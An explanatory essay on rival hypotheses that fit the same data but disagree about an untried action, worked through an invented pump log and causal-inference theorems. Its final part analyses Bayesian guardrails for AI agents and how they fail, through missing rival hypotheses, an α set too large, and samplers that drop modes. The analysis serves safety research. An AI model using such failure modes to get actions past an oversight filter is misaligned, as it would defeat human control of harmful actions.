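# Rival hypotheses that fit the same data but disagree about a proposed action

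## What a fit check tests and what a proposed action asks

Two hypotheses are rivals about a proposed action when they fit the data collected so far about equally well but predict different outcomes for that action. Such cases arise wherever people want to try something untried, such as giving a drug to patients of a kind no trial has enrolled, or running a machine outside its usual settings. The danger is greatest when somebody has written down only one of the two hypotheses. A harmful action can then look safe, because that hypothesis passes every test of fit and nobody has a second prediction to compare with its own. Computer scientists face the same problem when they design filters that use a set of hypotheses to estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to do harm.

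Here, a hypothesis is an account of how some part of the world works, specific enough to give probabilities to both past data and the outcomes of actions. A fit check is any test that compares a hypothesis's predictions with existing data or with more data of the same kind. A hypothesis can fit past data well and still be wrong about a new action.

### The pump log

An invented plant has machinery that sometimes overheats and a cooling pump with two settings, high and low. Throughout the 1,000 hours in the plant's log, operators ran the pump on high when the load was high and on low when it was low, so two of the four combinations of load and pump setting never occurred.

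| | Pump on high | Pump on low |
|---|---|---|
| High load | 300 hours, 3 overheats | no hours |
| Low load | no hours | 700 hours, 7 overheats |

The machinery overheated in 1% of the hours in each row, so an engineer might well conclude that the pump makes no difference. Under this pump-irrelevant hypothesis, overheating has a 1% chance each hour, whatever the pump does.

The plant's manager now proposes to run the pump on low in high-load hours too. The plant can accept at most a 5% risk of overheating per hour, or an average of 15 overheats in 300 hours. If the pump-irrelevant hypothesis is right, there will be about 3 overheats in the next 300 high-load hours, as before, and the change is safe. The decision depends on how far to trust that hypothesis.

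### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics has a standard way of weighing hypotheses against one another. Each starts with a prior, which is its probability as judged before the data came in. The likelihood is the probability of exactly these data if the hypothesis is true. Multiply the two, rescale so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to one, and the outcome is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis in the light of the data. With H for a hypothesis and D for the data,

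P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D),

where P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses under consideration.

Suppose a colleague of the engineer thinks the chance of overheating is 2% an hour, again whatever the pump does. The two views start with equal priors. At 1%, a log with 10 overheats and 990 quiet hours in a given order has probability 0.01^10 × 0.99^990. At 2%, the probability is 0.02^10 × 0.98^990, which is about 23 times smaller. The posterior of the 1% view therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.96.

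The sum P(D) includes only the listed hypotheses, so a posterior is a share of belief within that list. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) imagined an investigator with three models whose posteriors were 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. He then supposed there was a fourth model, unknown to the investigator, that was a thousand times more probable, given the data, than the other three together. Had the investigator included it, the third model's posterior would have been about 0.000998.

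### Why hypotheses have to be sampled

The engineer and the colleague can list their hypotheses on one line, but many real problems have too many hypotheses for that. A hypothesis is often a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it, where no chain of arrows leads back to its start. With ten variables in a fixed order and arrows allowed only from earlier ones to later ones, there are 45 possible arrows. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2^45 graphs, about 35 trillion, and other orders add more. Keeping only the best graph is a poor solution because, as Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, a single graph can give badly calibrated predictions, especially when data are scarce.

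Statisticians therefore draw a sample in which each hypothesis should appear about as often as its posterior probability implies, and average the predictions over the sample. The sampler needs prior times likelihood only for the graphs it visits, not the sum over all possible graphs. The older technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from one graph to the next by small changes, such as adding or removing an arrow, and can be slow to get from one region of the space to another. Deleu and colleagues instead build each graph from scratch. Starting with no arrows, a neural network repeatedly chooses whether to add an arrow or stop, and a mask rules out any arrow that would close a loop. Training adjusts these choices until the network generates each graph with probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. On small graphs, where the researchers could compute the exact posterior,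 the sampler approximated it accurately.

That comparison is usually infeasible for larger problems. A sample of thousands of graphs also leaves out nearly all of the trillions of possible graphs. This does no harm as long as the missing graphs together have little posterior probability, or make much the same predictions as the sampled ones about the decision at hand.

### Observing a value and setting it

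The manager's proposal also differs from the log because the manager wants to choose the pump's setting, while the log records settings that people observed. This difference doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, and statisticians write it as do(A = a) to distinguish it from observing that A has the value a.

Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give a small example. One variable affects a target Y, which in turn affects a variable Z, with some random noise at each step. Y averages zero, and Z is about ten times Y. If we observe Z = 10, we should expect Y to be near 1, because a high Z usually comes from a high Y. But if we force Z to 10, we should still expect Y to be zero, because Z has no effect on Y.

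In the pump log, P(overheat | pump on low) is 7 in 700, or 1%. But operators put the pump on low only when the load was low, so a low setting in the log was also a sign of an easy hour. The manager needs P(overheat | load high, do(pump on low)), where the pump is put on low during a high-load hour and the setting is no longer a sign of an easy one. Under the pump-irrelevant hypothesis both probabilities are 1%, but their equality is an assumption of the hypothesis and was not derived from the log.

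### The posterior predictive check

Before relying on the hypothesis, a careful engineer would at least test whether it describes the log. Box distinguished estimation, which means assuming a model and working out what the data imply about its unknowns, from criticism, which means questioning the model itself. A posterior is used for estimation and carries no information for criticism, so he proposed comparing the data with what the model would have predicted. In one of his examples, a model predicts success in about 20% of trials, and an experimenter runs ten. Three successes are unremarkable, because outcomes no more probable than that have a total probability of 0.42 under the model. For eight successes the total is 0.0013, which is strong reason to doubt the model.

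Box simulated from the prior, but the version now in common use simulates from the posterior. Rubin (1984) formally defined this version in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, building on an idea that Irwin Guttman introduced in 1967. Blei (2011), in the lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, quotes Rubin's guiding question: "what would we expect to see in hypothetical replications of the study" that produced the data? If the model is sound, the replications should resemble the real data in the respects that matter. For the pump log, the procedure is as follows.

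1. Draw a value for each unknown parameter from the posterior. The pump-irrelevant hypothesis has one parameter, the hourly chance of overheating, and fixes it at 1%, so every draw is 1%.
2. Simulate a log with that value. Keep the 300 high-load and 700 low-load hours with their pump settings, and let chance decide, at 1% an hour, which of them overheat.
3. Compute a statistic that summarises the simulated log. The obvious one is the total number of overheats.
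4. Repeat many times and see where the real log's value, 10, falls among the simulated values.

About 54% of the simulated logs contain 10 or more overheats, so the posterior predictive p-value is 0.54. Ten overheats are therefore an ordinary result under the hypothesis, whereas a p-value close to 0 or 1 would have been a warning. The hypothesis could have failed this test, because the p-value would have been about 0.003 if the log had shown 20 overheats.

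When the rate is fixed in advance, the check reduces to the ordinary binomial significance test, as Box noted of his own example. An engineer less sure of the 1% could treat the rate as unknown and give every value the same prior weight. The draws in step 1 then scatter around 1.1% and the proportion is about 0.59, so the verdict is the same. Splitting the log by load does not change the verdict either. At 1% an hour, the chance of 3 or more overheats in the high-load hours is about 0.58, and the chance of 7 or more in the low-load hours is about 0.55.

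*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method by letting the statistic in step 3 depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data. The statistic can then measure the distance between the data and the model itself, whereas earlier statistics measured the distance to the model's best fit. One example uses deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64 and assumes that the death rate rises with age, and ever more steeply. The simulated deaths were further from the model than the real ones in only 6.3% of the simulations, which is a borderline result, and plots of the simulated data showed that the poor fit was mainly at the later ages.

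A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. According to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, failure strongly indicates that something is wrong, but a posterior that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting value might pass perfectly without being correct. The pump-irrelevant hypothesis is close to that case. Its 1% is the log's own average, so it could hardly have failed a check on the total number of overheats. Blei lists the related complaint that the check uses the data twice, to fit the model and to test it, and his answer is to test on data held back from the fitting. The engineer could do that by fitting the rate on half the log and checking it against the other half.

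### The hours missing from the log

Holding data back would fix the double use, but step 2 would still keep the check from answering the manager's question. Rubin required the user of a check to define precisely what counts as a replication. Gelman and colleagues define it as the data that would appear if the same experiment ran again tomorrow, with chosen features held constant. In their insurance example, they held the number of people insured at each age constant and let only the deaths vary. The pump simulation holds the loads and settings constant and lets only the overheats vary. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes a replicated data set as "of the same size and shape as the original", so a million simulated logs will not contain one high-load hour with the pump on low. A cleverer statistic would not help, because the engineer would compute it from logs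 with the same two empty cells. Another thousand real hours under the present operating rule would also leave those cells empty.

Statisticians have extended the check to causal questions, but the extended check has the same limit. In *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference*, Tran, Ruiz and colleagues (2016) test a model of what an action causes using logged cases in which somebody took the action. They divide each case's contribution by the probability of the action in those circumstances, so cases in which the action was unlikely count for more. They must assume that, given the recorded circumstances, nothing else links the choice of action to the outcomes it would have, and they stress that no data of this kind can test that assumption. The assumption may well be true in the plant, since operators chose the setting by the load, which the log records. But the probability of a low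 setting in a high-load hour was zero, so the log contains no such hour to weight.

Blei also records the objection that these checks cannot settle hard decisions, such as rocket launches or drug approvals. His reply is "Don't." The manager's decision is a smaller one of the same type. The check showed that 1% an hour describes the two filled cells in the table well. The proposal would move every high-load hour, about 300 in each thousand, into the empty cell at the top right, where the 1% is an extrapolation. A second hypothesis that agreed about the filled cells but put the risk in the empty cell far above 5% would have passed the same check with the same 0.54.

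## Why a rival can pass every fit check

One such hypothesis is that at high load the machinery produces more heat than it can shed unless the pump runs on high, while at low load the low setting is enough. Under this pump-needed hypothesis, the hourly chance of overheating is 1% in both kinds of hour in the log, and 60% in a high-load hour with the pump on low.

| | Hours in the log | Overheats | Risk if the pump is irrelevant | Risk if the pump is needed |
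|---|---|---|---|---|
| High load, pump on high | 300 | 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Low load, pump on low | 700 | 7 | 1% | 1% |
| High load, pump on low (the proposal) | 0 | no data | 1% | 60% |

Over 300 high-load hours with the pump on low, the pump-irrelevant hypothesis predicts about 3 overheats and the pump-needed hypothesis predicts about 180. The plant can accept up to 15, so the two hypotheses are rivals because they disagree about whether the manager's proposal would keep overheats within that limit.

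### Why the odds never move

The likelihood of the log is the product of one factor for each hour. Under the pump-needed hypothesis, the high-load hours contribute 0.01^3 × 0.99^297 and the low-load hours contribute 0.01^7 × 0.99^693. Multiplying these gives 0.01^10 × 0.99^990, the same likelihood as under the pump-irrelevant hypothesis. The 60% is not a factor in the product because no logged hour combined high load with a low pump setting.

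To compare two hypotheses, divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other. P(D) cancels, which leaves

P(needed | D) / P(irrelevant | D) = [P(needed) / P(irrelevant)] × [P(D | needed) / P(D | irrelevant)].

The last fraction is 1, so if the engineer began by thinking the pump-irrelevant hypothesis nine times as probable as its rival, that ratio is the same after the 1,000 hours and would be the same after a million hours under the same operating rule. By contrast, the log already counts against the colleague's 2% view by a factor of 23, and 10,000 hours with the same rate of overheating would raise that factor to tens of trillions.

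The argument doesn't depend on the 60% figure. The engineer could instead spread belief about the risk in the empty cell evenly over every value from 0 to 100%. As long as the prior doesn't link that risk to the risks in the other cells, the posterior stays the same even spread, however long the log grows. The pump-irrelevant hypothesis is the extreme case of such a link, since it makes all the risks equal by assumption.

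Fit checks fail to separate the two hypotheses for the same reason. A check uses the recorded data and the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to data of that kind. Both are the same for the two hypotheses, so the result must be the same too. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.54 for each, and any other statistic computed from logs like these would also match. Testing on held-out hours doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict a 1% risk of overheating in every hour. A surprise score, which measures how improbable each new observation was, doesn't help either, because an overheat scores 6.6 bits and a quiet hour 0.014 bits under both hypotheses.

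Hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they assign the same probabilities to every result that the current method of data collection could produce. Weichwald and Peters conclude that a goodness-of-fit test on observational data can refute a model of the observations, but that refuting a model of interventions also requires results from interventions.

### When more hours would help

A cell in the log can be empty for different reasons, and we can't tell which from the log alone. Suppose an automatic interlock ties the pump to the load. Then the combination of high load and the pump on low has probability zero under present practice, and more logging won't produce an example.

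If operators set the pump by hand, somebody will occasionally forget. If this happens in 1 hour in 2,000, the chance of no such hour in a log of 1,000 is 0.9995^1000, or 61%, so the cell will probably be empty even though the combination is possible. After about 6,000 hours, the chance of at least one example rises to 95%. A single example would shift the odds by a factor of 60 towards the pump-needed hypothesis if the machinery overheats in that hour, or by a factor of about 2.5 the other way if it doesn't.

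The log may also already contain an hour that distinguishes the hypotheses, even though the fit check doesn't reveal it. Suppose an operator once left the pump on low at high load and the machinery overheated, bringing the total to 11 overheats in 1,000 hours. Under the pump-irrelevant hypothesis, the chance of 11 or more is still about 0.42, so the hypothesis easily passes a check on the total. Yet an engineer who had given the pump-needed hypothesis a 10% chance would now give it 87%. A check confined to high-load hours with the pump on low would also catch the problem, because one overheat in one such hour has a probability of only 1% under the pump-irrelevant hypothesis. But an engineer who has never suspected the pump has little reason to examine that overheat separately from the other 10.

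### Why it matters that the rival is missing

The candidate set is the set of hypotheses that a reviewer or an automatic filter consults. If it contains both pump hypotheses, the engineer sees that one predicts a risk of 1% and the other a risk of 60%, while the plant's limit is 5%. The engineer can't tell from the log which is right, but can see that they disagree about whether the proposed action is within the limit.

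A rival may be missing from the candidate set because nobody formulated it or because the sampler never produced it. If the pump-needed hypothesis is missing, the check still returns 0.54, and the only prediction for the proposal is 1%. Adding more candidates may not help. The engineer could include a hundred versions of the pump-irrelevant hypothesis, with risks from 0.5% to 2%, and every one would put the proposal below the limit. The spread among their predictions would be narrow because the log tightly constrains the risk in the logged hours. A spread can only measure disagreement among the included hypotheses, so a narrow one doesn't show that a prediction is safe to use, though people often read it that way.

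### Rivals when no cell is empty

An empty cell is easy to spot in a table of two variables, but rivals can also arise when every combination of recorded values is common. Weichwald and Peters show this with two models of the same two variables, A and B, both averaging zero.

- In one model, B causes A. B varies at random with variance 1, and A equals B plus independent noise of variance 1.
- In the other, A causes B. A varies at random with variance 2, and B equals half of A plus independent noise of variance 1/2.

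With noise from the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, both models give A variance 2, B variance 1 and a covariance of 1. Those numbers determine the whole joint distribution, so any sample has exactly the same likelihood under both models. If A is set to 3, B still averages 0 in the first model, because A has no effect on it, but averages 1.5 in the second. Weichwald and Peters warn that when software picks the model with the highest likelihood, its choice between two such models may depend on starting values or numerical precision. They also add a third variable that depends on A and B in the same way in both models. The models agree about any intervention on this variable, so two models that disagree about one action can fully agree about another.

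*Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any linear model with normal noise in which one variable causes the other, another such model with the arrow reversed has the same joint distribution. Graphs that can match each other in this way are Markov equivalent, and Verma and Pearl proved a simple criterion for recognising them in 1990. As *Causal KL* (O'Donnell, Korb and Allison, 2021) explains it, two graphs are equivalent when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same uncovered collisions. An uncovered collision is a place where arrows from two variables meet at a third, with no link between the first two.

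In one example, the variables are rain, a wet lawn and a wet newspaper. Rain may wet both, or a chain of causes may run from lawn to rain to newspaper, or from newspaper to rain to lawn. The chains defy common sense, but we can't rule them out from the data, because all three graphs imply that lawn and newspaper are correlated and that the correlation vanishes once we know whether it rained. The only other arrangement with rain in the middle, in which lawn and newspaper both cause rain, implies that lawn and newspaper are independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, is zero between any two of the three equivalent graphs once their parameters match. We could tell these three apart by making it rain, or by running a sprinkler as a substitute.

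This equivalence is harmless when a graph is used only to record which variables are independent, because any member of the equivalence class will do, as Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) point out in *Position*. The choice matters when the graph has to predict an intervention. They hold that ordinary probability theory can handle causal questions without special notation, but only if the modeller writes down a joint model of the world as observed and the world after the action. This makes the link between the two worlds an explicit assumption. In their example of aspirin and headaches, the assumption is that a given dose has the same effect on a headache of given severity whether the patient chose the dose or somebody assigned it.

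Verma and Pearl's criterion also assumes that the data include every relevant variable, and hidden causes add more rivals. O'Donnell and colleagues recall that the statistician Ronald Fisher explained the correlation between smoking and lung cancer by a gene that might cause both. Data on smoking and cancer alone can't rule this out, and it predicts that quitting smoking would not reduce a person's risk of cancer. The way people are selected into the data can also create rivals. Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, note that obesity and mortality could be negatively correlated among hospital patients, though they are positively correlated in the general population, because an underweight patient may well be seriously ill. They work out which causal structures interventions can tell apart when hidden causes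 and selection are both possible. Some pairs can't be told apart by observation alone but differ under intervention. Others remain indistinguishable under every intervention on the recorded variables, so someone choosing among those interventions doesn't need to know which is right.

### How general the problem is

Even when a table has patients in every cell, a hidden variable can define a group that never receives the treatment. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe patients who may or may not receive a treatment and may or may not recover, with a quarter of the patients in each of the four cells. These data fit a treatment that does nothing, in which case half the patients would recover if everybody received it. But suppose that patients differ in two hidden traits, each present in half of them, independently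 of the other. Those with the first trait always recover. Those without it recover only if they have the second trait and receive the treatment. Patients receive the treatment only if they have both traits or neither. The table still has a quarter of the patients in each cell, yet treating everybody would now raise recovery to three quarters. The data don't show the benefit because the only patients whom the treatment would help never receive it. If the outcome is death instead of recovery, the same construction hides a treatment that raises deaths from a half to three quarters.

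The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the same work, shows how general this is. It concerns structural causal models, which have a rule for computing each variable from other variables and from hidden background factors, together with probabilities for those factors. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a constant. Every such model answers three layers of question:

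1. what people will observe if they leave the system alone;
2. what will happen under an intervention;
3. what would have happened in a particular past case if somebody had acted differently.

A higher layer collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer. According to the theorem, this almost never happens.

Here, "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of having a collapse. Exceptions exist, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, although the probability of that is zero. In one exception, the first variable is a coin flip and the second is an exact copy of it. Observations and experiments together are enough to answer every question about what would have happened in that model.

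The manager has to go from observing to intervening, and for that step the result has no exceptions. Every model has another that matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. When the true model contains any dependence between variables, Bareinboim and colleagues build the second model from a single hidden factor that drives all the recorded variables, so none of them affects any other. When the true model contains no dependence, they add a dependence that the observations don't show, as in the example of the patients.

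The theorem is not, in its authors' words, "a general impossibility result for causal inferences", and much of their work is about assumptions that make such inferences possible. It guarantees a disagreement about some intervention, but that may not be the one under discussion, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the disagreement. It also doesn't take plausibility into account. A hidden factor that sets the load, moves the pump and overheats the machinery would match the log perfectly, but no engineer would worry about it. The pump-needed hypothesis is worrying because it is physically reasonable, which has to be judged separately from the theorem.

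Researchers can rule out rivals by assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a well-known case. If there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, then observational data are enough to recover the whole model. But anyone who relies on such an assumption needs some reason to believe it, and the paper proves a limit on how far data can provide one. The theorem concerns inferring from experiments what would have happened in past cases. The models in which this inference needs no further assumptions form a "meagre" set, meaning one that is topologically negligible, and no statistical procedure could verify that the true model belongs to such a set. Data therefore cannot verify, in the same sense, any general assumption strong enough to justify the inference, even when the time order of the variables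 is known.

### A floor under the error

These theorems assume unlimited data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) also covers finite data. The paper is mostly about an algorithm for choosing interventions, but it begins with a limit on what any procedure can learn without intervening.

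In this setting, every variable is yes or no, there are no causal loops, and each case in the data is an independent draw. The learner, meaning any procedure that turns data into a hypothesis, is given which variables directly affect which. It only has to infer the value each variable takes for each combination of its direct causes. If there is no noise, one example of a combination shows the variable's value for that combination but not for any other. With m combinations unseen, 2^m hypotheses fit the data without error, all with the same likelihood, so ten unseen combinations leave 1,024 hypotheses.

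Khanzadeh and colleagues divide the unseen combinations, as we could with the pump log, into those that the present regime will eventually produce and those that it never will. As data accumulate, only the second group remains unseen, and held-out data can't distinguish hypotheses that differ only on those combinations. This is still true when the data are noisy, because the data still don't show what would happen under those combinations.

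Their first theorem, the observational floor, concerns a hypothesis's interventional risk, the share of permitted interventions whose outcome it gets wrong. Consider the two hypotheses that fit the data but disagree about the largest share of permitted interventions. For any learner, at least one hypothesis that fits the data would, if true, make the learner's expected risk at least half that share. This is because wherever the two hypotheses disagree, an answer that matches one contradicts the other. The learner's risk if the first is true and its risk if the second is true therefore add up to at least the share on which they disagree, so one of the two risks is at least half of it.

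In a yes-or-no version of the pump example, running the pump on low during a high-load hour either always leads to overheating or never does. If the manager's proposal is the only intervention in question, the two hypotheses disagree completely, and the floor is one half, meaning that no analysis of the log can guarantee a better chance of being right than a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result. In practice, an engineer may do much better by using knowledge of pumps that isn't in the log. The floor also drops to zero if the hypotheses that fit agree about every permitted intervention. But if some combination can never occur under present practice, and a permitted intervention would reveal a difference between the hypotheses there, the floor stays above zero however much data is collected. The setting is narrow and the paper is a preprint, but the argument is simple enough to check by hand.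 The result is stronger because it holds even for a learner who knows the causal graph in advance, and a learner without that knowledge could do no better.

### What model criticism can still test

Fit checks are still useful for causal hypotheses when people have sometimes tried the action. Tran and colleagues' extended check tests two parts of a causal model separately. The assignment model describes who receives the action, and the outcome model describes what follows with and without it. In a simulation with 10,000 cases and ten background measurements, a correct model passed. The outcome check failed when the researchers left one measurement out of the outcome model, and the assignment check failed when they made the assignment model incorrect instead.

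On real data, the method showed how the models needed to change. In a study of pesticide treatment in city apartments, the first outcome model failed because cockroach counts varied more than it allowed. A version in which the variance grew in proportion to the average described the data best. In a randomised experiment on an educational television programme around 1970, two simple models failed, but a more complex one passed. It had separate effects for each school grade and a separate baseline for each pair of classes.

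At the plant, the same assignment check would reject the idea that operators choose the pump setting at random, since the setting matched the load in all 1,000 hours. The outcome check would count against the colleague's 2% view, because 10 or fewer overheats would have a probability of only about 1% under that view.

Tran and colleagues name a second assumption that their checks can't test, in addition to the assumption that nothing unrecorded links the choice of action to its outcomes. The second assumption is about how a single individual's outcomes with and without the action are related, for instance whether the patients who recover with a drug are the same ones who would have recovered without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient. This assumption matters for explaining individual cases, but the manager doesn't need it to estimate the average risk per hour.

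A model can't be tested in the empty cell by using its own predictions to fill in the unobserved outcomes and then running the check on the completed data. The filled-in values agree with the model whether or not it is right. When Tran and colleagues tried this in their simulation, the spoiled outcome model passed. The resulting bias is proportional to the model's error and to the probability that a case did not receive the action. In the manager's proposal that probability is one, because nobody has ever run the pump on low at high load, so the check would miss the whole error. For 300 imaginary hours in that cell, the pump-irrelevant hypothesis would predict about 3 overheats and the pump-needed hypothesis about 180, and both would pass.

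## What a missing rival does to a Bayesian guardrail

The manager could leave the decision to a guardrail, a filter that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works out what such a filter can guarantee for an AI agent when nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to check each action just before the agent takes it, because nobody can test an AI system on every possible input, and an evaluation that finds no bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

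In a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio gives his reasons for making the filter Bayesian. The usual training methods tend to settle on one hypothesis and ignore others that fit equally well, so the system can be confidently wrong about a high-stakes action. A system that kept track of every plausible hypothesis could refuse any action that at least one of them predicted would cause major harm. If the true hypothesis predicted such harm, at least one plausible hypothesis would too, so the system would refuse.

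Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions amounts to a vote, which can go wrong when the member who is right is in the minority. The highest risk that any member predicts can never be lower than the true risk. The mathematics also accounts for how plausible each theory is, but it still depends on one member being right.

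### When the data identify the truth

The simplest guarantee, Proposition 3.1, has three conditions:

- each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution;
- the true hypothesis is on the guardrail's list, with a prior above zero;
- no two hypotheses on the list give the same probabilities to the observations.

The posterior of the true hypothesis then tends to 1 as data accumulate. Proposition 3.3 uses this result in a safety rule that multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts for the action, then takes the predicted probability of harm from the hypothesis with the largest product. After enough data, that probability is at least as high as the true risk, though the proposition doesn't specify how much is enough.

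Observationally equivalent hypotheses violate the third condition. Each observation raises the log odds of the true hypothesis over another by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the true rate of overheating is 1%, the divergence from the colleague's 2% view is about 0.0031 per hour, which gives the factor of 23 after 1,000 hours. The divergence between the pump-irrelevant and pump-needed hypotheses is zero.

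The safety rule can then fail in a way that further hours under the present regime will never correct. Suppose the pump-needed hypothesis is true and has a prior of 0.1. Multiplying its prior by its prediction gives 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06, compared with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the pump-irrelevant hypothesis, so the rule uses the 60% prediction and blocks the proposal. If the prior is 0.01 instead, the products are 0.006 and 0.0099, so the rule uses the 1% prediction and lets the proposal through. The decision changes at a prior of about 0.016.

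The true hypothesis may be missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the list contains only a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time (they use a general bias, of which 60% is one case). The posterior never settles. An excess of 30 heads over tails is quite ordinary after 1,000 flips, but it gives odds of about 190,000 to 1 for the 60% coin, and a later excess of tails reverses them. This sort of error can be detected, because about 500 heads in 1,000 flips would fail a fit check under either hypothesis.

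When the true hypothesis is not on the list, the posterior generally concentrates on the listed hypotheses closest to the true distribution of the observations. In the pump log, the pump-irrelevant hypothesis matches that distribution exactly. So if the pump-needed hypothesis is true but missing, the posterior behaves just as it would if the pump-irrelevant hypothesis were true.

### A bound that allows equivalent hypotheses

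An agent's observations are rarely independent, since each action affects what it sees next. For such data, Bengio and colleagues prove weaker results that don't require the hypotheses to make different predictions about observations. The true hypothesis must still be on the list with a prior above zero.

Proposition 4.2 limits how far misleading data can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of failure, that posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The proof uses the reciprocal of the posterior. If the true hypothesis generates the data, this reciprocal does not rise on average from one observation to the next, and a positive quantity with that property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The paper compares the reciprocal to a share price: if such a rise were more likely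 than δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for the rise.

The limit is close to the best possible. In the paper's example, two hypotheses disagree only about the first observation. The true hypothesis gives the actual result probability δ, the false one gives it probability 1, and they make identical predictions from then on. If δ is 0.05 and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, the first observation lowers its posterior to about 0.0055, and no later data can raise it.

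To make use of this, the guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For the hypothesis in place n, the condition is

P(Hₙ | D) ≥ α × [P(H₁ | D) + … + P(Hₙ | D)].

The hypotheses that pass form the candidate set. If α is 1, the set contains only the most probable hypothesis, and a smaller α lets in less probable ones. Proposition 4.4 states that if

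α < δ × (prior of the true hypothesis),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth is in the candidate set at every moment. Proposition 4.5 draws the conclusion for safety: with the same probability, the true risk of any action at any time is no higher than the highest risk predicted in the candidate set. This covers actions that nobody has tried, because it relies on keeping the true hypothesis in the set, and the data needn't single it out.

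### The pump proposal under two rules

Give the pump-irrelevant hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and the pump-needed hypothesis a prior of 0.1. The log leaves both numbers unchanged. A guardrail that averages over the posterior estimates the risk of the proposal as

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

A guardrail that follows Proposition 4.5 uses the worst case in its candidate set. With δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the pump-needed hypothesis easily qualifies for the set and the estimate is 60%.

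| Hypotheses the guardrail consults | Average | Worst case | Verdict at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.9% | 60% | Both rules block |
| Only the pump-irrelevant one | 1% | 1% | Both rules pass |

If the pump-needed hypothesis is missing, the pump-irrelevant hypothesis has a posterior of 1, so the average and the maximum both equal its prediction. Changing α makes no difference because there is no other hypothesis to admit. If the missing hypothesis is true, the guardrail approves a harmful change.

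The choice of rule matters when the rival is present but improbable. Averaging blocks the proposal only if the pump-needed hypothesis has a posterior above about 6.8%. At 1%, the average is 1.6% and the proposal passes, while the worst-case rule blocks it if α is small enough. But if α is too large, the worst-case rule can be less cautious than averaging. With the original priors and α at 0.2, the pump-needed hypothesis drops out of the candidate set, so the worst-case estimate is 1% while the average is 6.9%.

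### How small α has to be

Setting α correctly requires a lower bound on the prior of the true hypothesis, although nobody knows which hypothesis that is. If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.000001, or 5 in 100 million.

A prior can easily be as low as one in a million. Bengio suggests halving a hypothesis's prior for every bit needed to describe it. Known theories would get relatively high priors, because the system could refer to one by its place in an encyclopedia of human knowledge. Picking one entry out of a million takes about 20 bits, which gives a prior of roughly one in a million. A new hypothesis that took 100 bits to write out, about a dozen characters of text, would have a prior below one in 10^30.

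Even at one in a million, the candidate set is hard to sample. If the most probable hypothesis has a posterior of one half and α is 5 in 100 million, the set can contain up to about 14 million hypotheses. A perfect sampler would draw a hypothesis with a posterior of 5 in 100 million about once every 20 million draws, and would need about 60 million draws for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. With 10,000 draws, the chance is 0.05%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the candidate set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

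The guardrail may not need the true hypothesis, because any hypothesis that predicts at least as much harm would give the same protection. A crude version of the hypothesis that the pump is needed would therefore be enough to stop the manager. The authors also hope to replace complete hypotheses with partial ones, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. They suggest searching directly for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm, because that is quicker than waiting for one to turn up in a sample.

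### Samplers that lose modes

Those figures assume a sampler that draws each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. Real samplers can entirely miss a mode, which is a hypothesis or cluster of similar hypotheses with high posterior probability. Bengio calls this the "really serious danger" because it can make the system confidently wrong about harm. He considers two other faults milder. If the sampler includes hypotheses it should have left out, the guardrail may block a harmless action. If it gets the probabilities slightly wrong, further training can correct them.

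This fault is hard to detect when a network learns from its own samples, because training corrects the network only on hypotheses it generates. Suppose the pump-needed hypothesis has a posterior of 10%, but the network generates it once in a million draws. A sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time. When it does, the guardrail will report a risk of 1%. If someone gave the network the hypothesis, its training error would reveal the mistake immediately.

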